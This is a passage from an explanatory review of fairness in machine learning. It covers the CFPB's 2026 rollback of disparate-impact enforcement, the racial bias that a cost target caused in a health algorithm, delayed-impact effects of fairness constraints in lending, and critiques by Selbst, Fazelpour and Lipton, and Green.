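Participants said they did this work mainly because government examiners visited regularly and asked to see it. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, their institution would not review its models for discrimination. Much of that pressure came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, which has since announced in a memo that it would no longer examine lenders for bias based on statistics alone. President Trump then issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025.

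The CFPB then changed its own rules through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB now reads the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes as not covering a practice's effects. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the regulator had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the Act came into force. About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it.

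The rule does not abolish disparate-impact law. The CFPB can change how it enforces the Act, but the courts decide what the Act means. Liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, which is why Mondaq's legal commentary *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether. Lenders therefore still have a clear federal reason to test mortgage models, but a weaker one to test models for car loans or credit cards.

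Opponents have filed two lawsuits to overturn the rule. One is in the federal court for the District of Columbia, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. The National Consumer Law Center represents them and announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

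Black and colleagues interviewed participants before the rule changed, so they could not see how lenders responded. If participants were right about why their employers ran these tests, many lenders will now search less thoroughly for fairer models, at least for non-housing loans.

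## Does meeting a fairness metric help the people affected?

A model can meet a fairness metric while the people it was supposed to help gain nothing or end up worse off. This can happen when the target variable poorly measures what people need, or when a "yes" decision harms some of the people who receive it. Several critics of the standard format argue that researchers should look beyond the model, though few of their alternatives have been tried and measured.

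### Predicting costs instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

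At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because the algorithm was trained to predict how much each patient would cost, and black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes reduce the care black patients receive.

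The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the next pair was equally ill. The black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not make the same swaps in advance, because they depended on the illnesses patients turned out to have that year.

A second experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data with different target variables. The highest-risk group was 14.1% black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The first group accounted for 16.5% of all costs and the second for 12.1%, so the model that predicted flare-ups was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

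### Why a check on costs would have found nothing

An auditor who tested the original scores against recorded costs would have found them well calibrated. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But someone who needs treatment and doesn't get it has low costs in these records, just as an undetected crime is missing from the COMPAS data. No metric calculated from costs alone can separate these patients from those who needed little treatment.

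Demographic parity does not use the target variable, but a hospital that enforced it here would have selected fewer black patients, even though they were sicker than white patients with the same scores. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so they were already roughly 60% more likely to be selected than white patients, and demographic parity requires equal rates.

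The study is also evidence that fairness metrics can be useful. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias with calibration, one of the standard metrics. They checked it against illness as well as cost, which required health records and a judgement about what the programme was for. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool meant to make this kind of check easier, though it only works with outcomes that have been recorded. In the health-cost case, its developers used it to compare three possible target variables with data on only 1,024 patients, and report that it identified the least biased one.

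The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This is good evidence that a better target changes which patients a model selects. Finding out whether those patients became healthier would require following them through the programme.

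### What a loan does to the borrower

Even with a sound target variable, equal access helps people only if the thing they get is good for them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examine this with a simple model of lending. Borrowers who repay gain points on their credit score, and borrowers who default lose points. In their simulations the gain is 75 points and the loss 150, so a borrower whose chance of repaying is p can expect a change of

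75p − 150(1 − p)

A borrower's expected change in credit score is positive only if their probability of repaying is above two thirds. A group's average change is the sum of the expected changes for everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the whole group. People who are refused a loan keep the same score.

Banks usually require a higher chance of repayment than the two-thirds at which a loan starts to raise the borrower's credit score on average. A bank that earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so if it seeks only profit, every loan it makes should raise the borrower's score on average. A fairness constraint can push it to lend to people whose chance of repayment is below two-thirds, and their scores would fall on average.

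Suppose such a bank has 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 540 people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance. In group B, 20 people have a 90% chance, 10 have a 75% chance, 30 have a 40% chance and 40 have a 10% chance. The bank lends to the same 540 people in group A under all three rules below.

| Rule | Loans in group B | Average change in group B's scores | Bank's profit |
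|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | +10.5 | $28,000 |
| Best for group B's scores | 30 | +12.4 | $27,750 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | −5.6 | $21,750 |

To equalise selection rates, the bank has to approve 60% of group B or turn away good customers in group A. Group A is so much larger that making bad loans in group B costs the bank less. The 30 borrowers with a 40% chance of repaying lose 60 points each on average, which more than cancels out what the other 30 gain.

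The harm begins when the bank lends to more than about 51% of group B, the share at which gains and losses balance in this example. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity will push a bank past this point if the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and the bank would, without the constraint, lend to more than that share of the other group. If group A had only 300 applicants with the same mix of risks, the bank would make more money by approving 30% of each group, which is also the best result for group B.

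Equal opportunity can also lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score, and it can lead a bank to lend to fewer people in that group than it would for profit alone. Liu and colleagues ran simulations on the Federal Reserve credit data that Hardt and colleagues had used. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score, but equal opportunity did not. When the bank lost ten times as much as it earned, neither metric lowered the score. Harm is also less likely if the bank underestimates how well a group repays, since some of the people it would refuse without a fairness constraint would benefit from a loan.

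These results depend on assumed gains and losses, and no bank tested them on borrowers. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone is doing, since a person might reasonably risk a lower score for a car that gets them to work. The reassuring result about profit depends on the bank being choosier than its customers need it to be, which may not be true of a lender that makes money from high fees on bad loans. Liu and colleagues show that demographic parity can hurt the people it is meant to favour, but they don't establish how often this happens.

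### Putting later effects into the calculation

Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average gain, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, the bank would make ten more loans in group B at a total cost of $250. But to use this method, the bank needs a reliable estimate of how a loan affects each kind of borrower.

Other researchers have developed methods for learning from such effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, an algorithm that checks a model's expected long-term effects before returning it. The user sets a tolerance, such as 5%, and the chance that ELF returns a model with unfair long-term effects is provably below that tolerance. If a fair model exists, ELF needs enough training data to find one. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness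 Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods of this type first learn from past records, then use later outcomes to estimate the long-term effect and adjust the decisions.

Causal models can trace longer chains of events. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that awards scholarships. A single parent who gets one can work fewer hours, study more, earn better grades and get into law school. A model that predicts only grades would leave out most of this chain. But data alone usually can't show which causal model is right, so researchers also need experiments or expert knowledge.

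Mathematics can therefore deal with the effects of a decision as well as the decision itself. The practical obstacle is a lack of data. A bank can follow its borrowers' credit scores for years, but it knows much less about what happens to the applicants it rejects.

### What researchers leave out

Computer scientists make problems manageable by ignoring most of the setting. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit causes trouble in fairness research, because fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace and the model is only one part of it. They describe five "traps":

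| Trap | The mistake |
|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair |
| Portability | Reusing a method in a setting it does not suit |
| Formalism | Assuming that a formula can capture everything fairness means |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people change their behaviour when a new tool arrives |
| Solutionism | Never asking whether the problem needs a technical solution |

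A risk tool can meet a fairness metric even when the court decisions made with it do not, which is an example of the framing trap. Suppose a tool satisfies demographic parity by recommending jail before trial for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule 10 of those 30 recommendations in one group and 3 in the other, they jail 20% of the first group and 27% of the second.

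How much human judgement changes an algorithm's effects varies from place to place. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were black. If the doctors had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors' decisions therefore did little to reduce the algorithm's bias.

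Good evidence supports the portability trap too, including Ding and colleagues' comparison of American states. The consequences of a mistake also change with the setting. A false positive in CV screening leads an employer to hold an unnecessary interview, while a false positive from a court's risk tool can put someone in jail.

The objection to the formalism trap, which is treating a metric as a definition of fairness, rests more on argument than on evidence. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal and firing her for poor work is not, although the outcome is the same. The 80% rule is only the first step in an American discrimination case, before the arguments about business need and less discriminatory alternatives. These are good reasons to avoid the trap, but a regulator still needs some measure to decide which employers to look at.

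The ripple effect trap has less support. Selbst and colleagues note that sentencing has at least seven purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and that a risk score concerns only the danger of releasing someone. They worry that judges who see the score will give that danger more weight. This is plausible, but they don't measure whether it happens.

Amsterdam's Participation Council raised an objection similar to the solutionism critique when it asked the city to abandon Smart Check. A paper that starts from a dataset and a prediction task cannot address this objection. But doing without the model is not necessarily fairer, since the city's caseworkers had also been biased.

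Selbst and colleagues recommend that researchers model at least one human element, such as how judges respond to scores, and state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. Their advice draws on studies of older technologies, and they do not compare fairness projects that followed it with projects that didn't.

### Ideal and non-ideal approaches

Fazelpour and Lipton draw a different criticism from political philosophy. In ideal theory, philosophers describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Fazelpour and Lipton see the standard format as a small version of this, in which a just society is one with equal rates between groups.

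A gap between groups doesn't show how it arose or who ought to fix it. Asian and white students attend American universities at different rates, as do black and white students, and both differences violate demographic parity. But Asian students are well represented despite past discrimination, while black students are under-represented because of it, so the same correction may not make sense for both.

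Fazelpour and Lipton's most concrete example comes from earlier research on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. Lipton and others tested methods for equalising admission rates for men and women without looking at an applicant's gender. These methods favour applicants who seem likely to be women, such as those interested in human-computer interaction. This puts women who apply to study machine learning, where there are fewer women, at a disadvantage. The result is strong evidence against this type of method. A lower threshold for all women would avoid the problem, although it might be illegal.

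Fazelpour and Lipton also point out that nearly all fairness metrics compare people with one another. A judge who refuses parole to everyone has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups, but violates the rights of prisoners who deserved release. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards as a remedy for levelling down, and these would rule out the judge's policy because treating everyone equally badly does not meet them.

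Fazelpour and Lipton propose a non-ideal approach instead, which starts from a specific injustice. Researchers ask what causes it, who has the responsibility and power to change it, and what a proposed remedy would do over time. Fazelpour and Lipton don't work through a full case, but Obermeyer and colleagues' study comes close to one. Obermeyer's team asked whether sick patients were missing out on care, traced the problem to the cost target, and took their findings to the company that could change that target.

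Fazelpour and Lipton accept that metrics are useful for finding disparities and that ideals can still serve as hypotheses about what might help. The two approaches also answer different questions. A hospital needs some ideal, such as equal access for equally ill patients, before it can call the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 illnesses unfair. It then needs to know the cause before it can choose a remedy. The non-ideal approach is much harder for researchers because it requires causal knowledge that is often unavailable and judgements that software cannot make.

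Meeting a metric can also protect a company from criticism. Fazelpour and Lipton quote the hiring company pymetrics as claiming that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias", a claim based only on demographic parity. A later audit by Bommasani and colleagues contradicted the claim for some jobs.

### Changing what happens after the decision

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that researchers should look at the institution using a model as well as the model itself. His main example is a risk tool that never makes a mistake. Black defendants in the COMPAS data had a higher recorded reoffending rate than white defendants, so a perfect tool would rate a larger share of them high-risk while satisfying both equalised odds and predictive parity. If the court jailed everyone with a high-risk rating, it would still jail black defendants more often.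 In Green's view, this would punish black communities for conditions that discrimination helped to create.

At least one metric, demographic parity, would show the difference in jailing rates in this example. But the court could equalise those rates only by making mistakes on purpose.

Green proposes three steps. The first is to ask whether the gap reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he thinks the usual fairness methods are appropriate. Otherwise, the second step is to look for reforms that reduce the underlying gap, such as better access to housing and education, or that make the decision less harmful to people who receive a bad rating. The third step, taken only after the second, is to ask whether an algorithm could help.

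Making a decision less harmful can help the people affected even when the fairness metric doesn't change. In Chouldechova's sentencing example, a 20-point gap in false positive rates added nearly five months to the average sentence of black defendants who would not have reoffended. If the court cut the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences from two years to six months, the extra time would fall to just over one month, although the gap in false positive rates would still be 20 points.

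Green cites some encouraging results for such reforms. Several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for people arrested for minor or non-violent offences, and observed no increase in reoffending. Some programmes have improved high-risk defendants' well-being and made them less likely to reoffend by offering them support instead of jail. For the third step, he points to states that use algorithms to help clear old criminal records, and to statistical studies that documented how police stop-and-search affected minorities.

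These results come from other researchers, and Green describes them only briefly. They support particular reforms, but nobody has tested whether teams that follow his three steps choose better reforms than teams that don't. His "escape" from the impossibility theorems is also partial. As long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a court still has to choose between metrics, though the choice matters less if fewer people go to jail because of it.

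A data scientist working for a court cannot build affordable housing or rewrite the bail laws, and judges have to decide this week's cases under existing laws. Green gives little guidance on where to set the threshold in the meantime. Kusner and Loftus offer two practical signs that an algorithm may be the wrong tool. One is that a person's ethnicity or other group membership influences almost every piece of information the model would use. The other is that earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.
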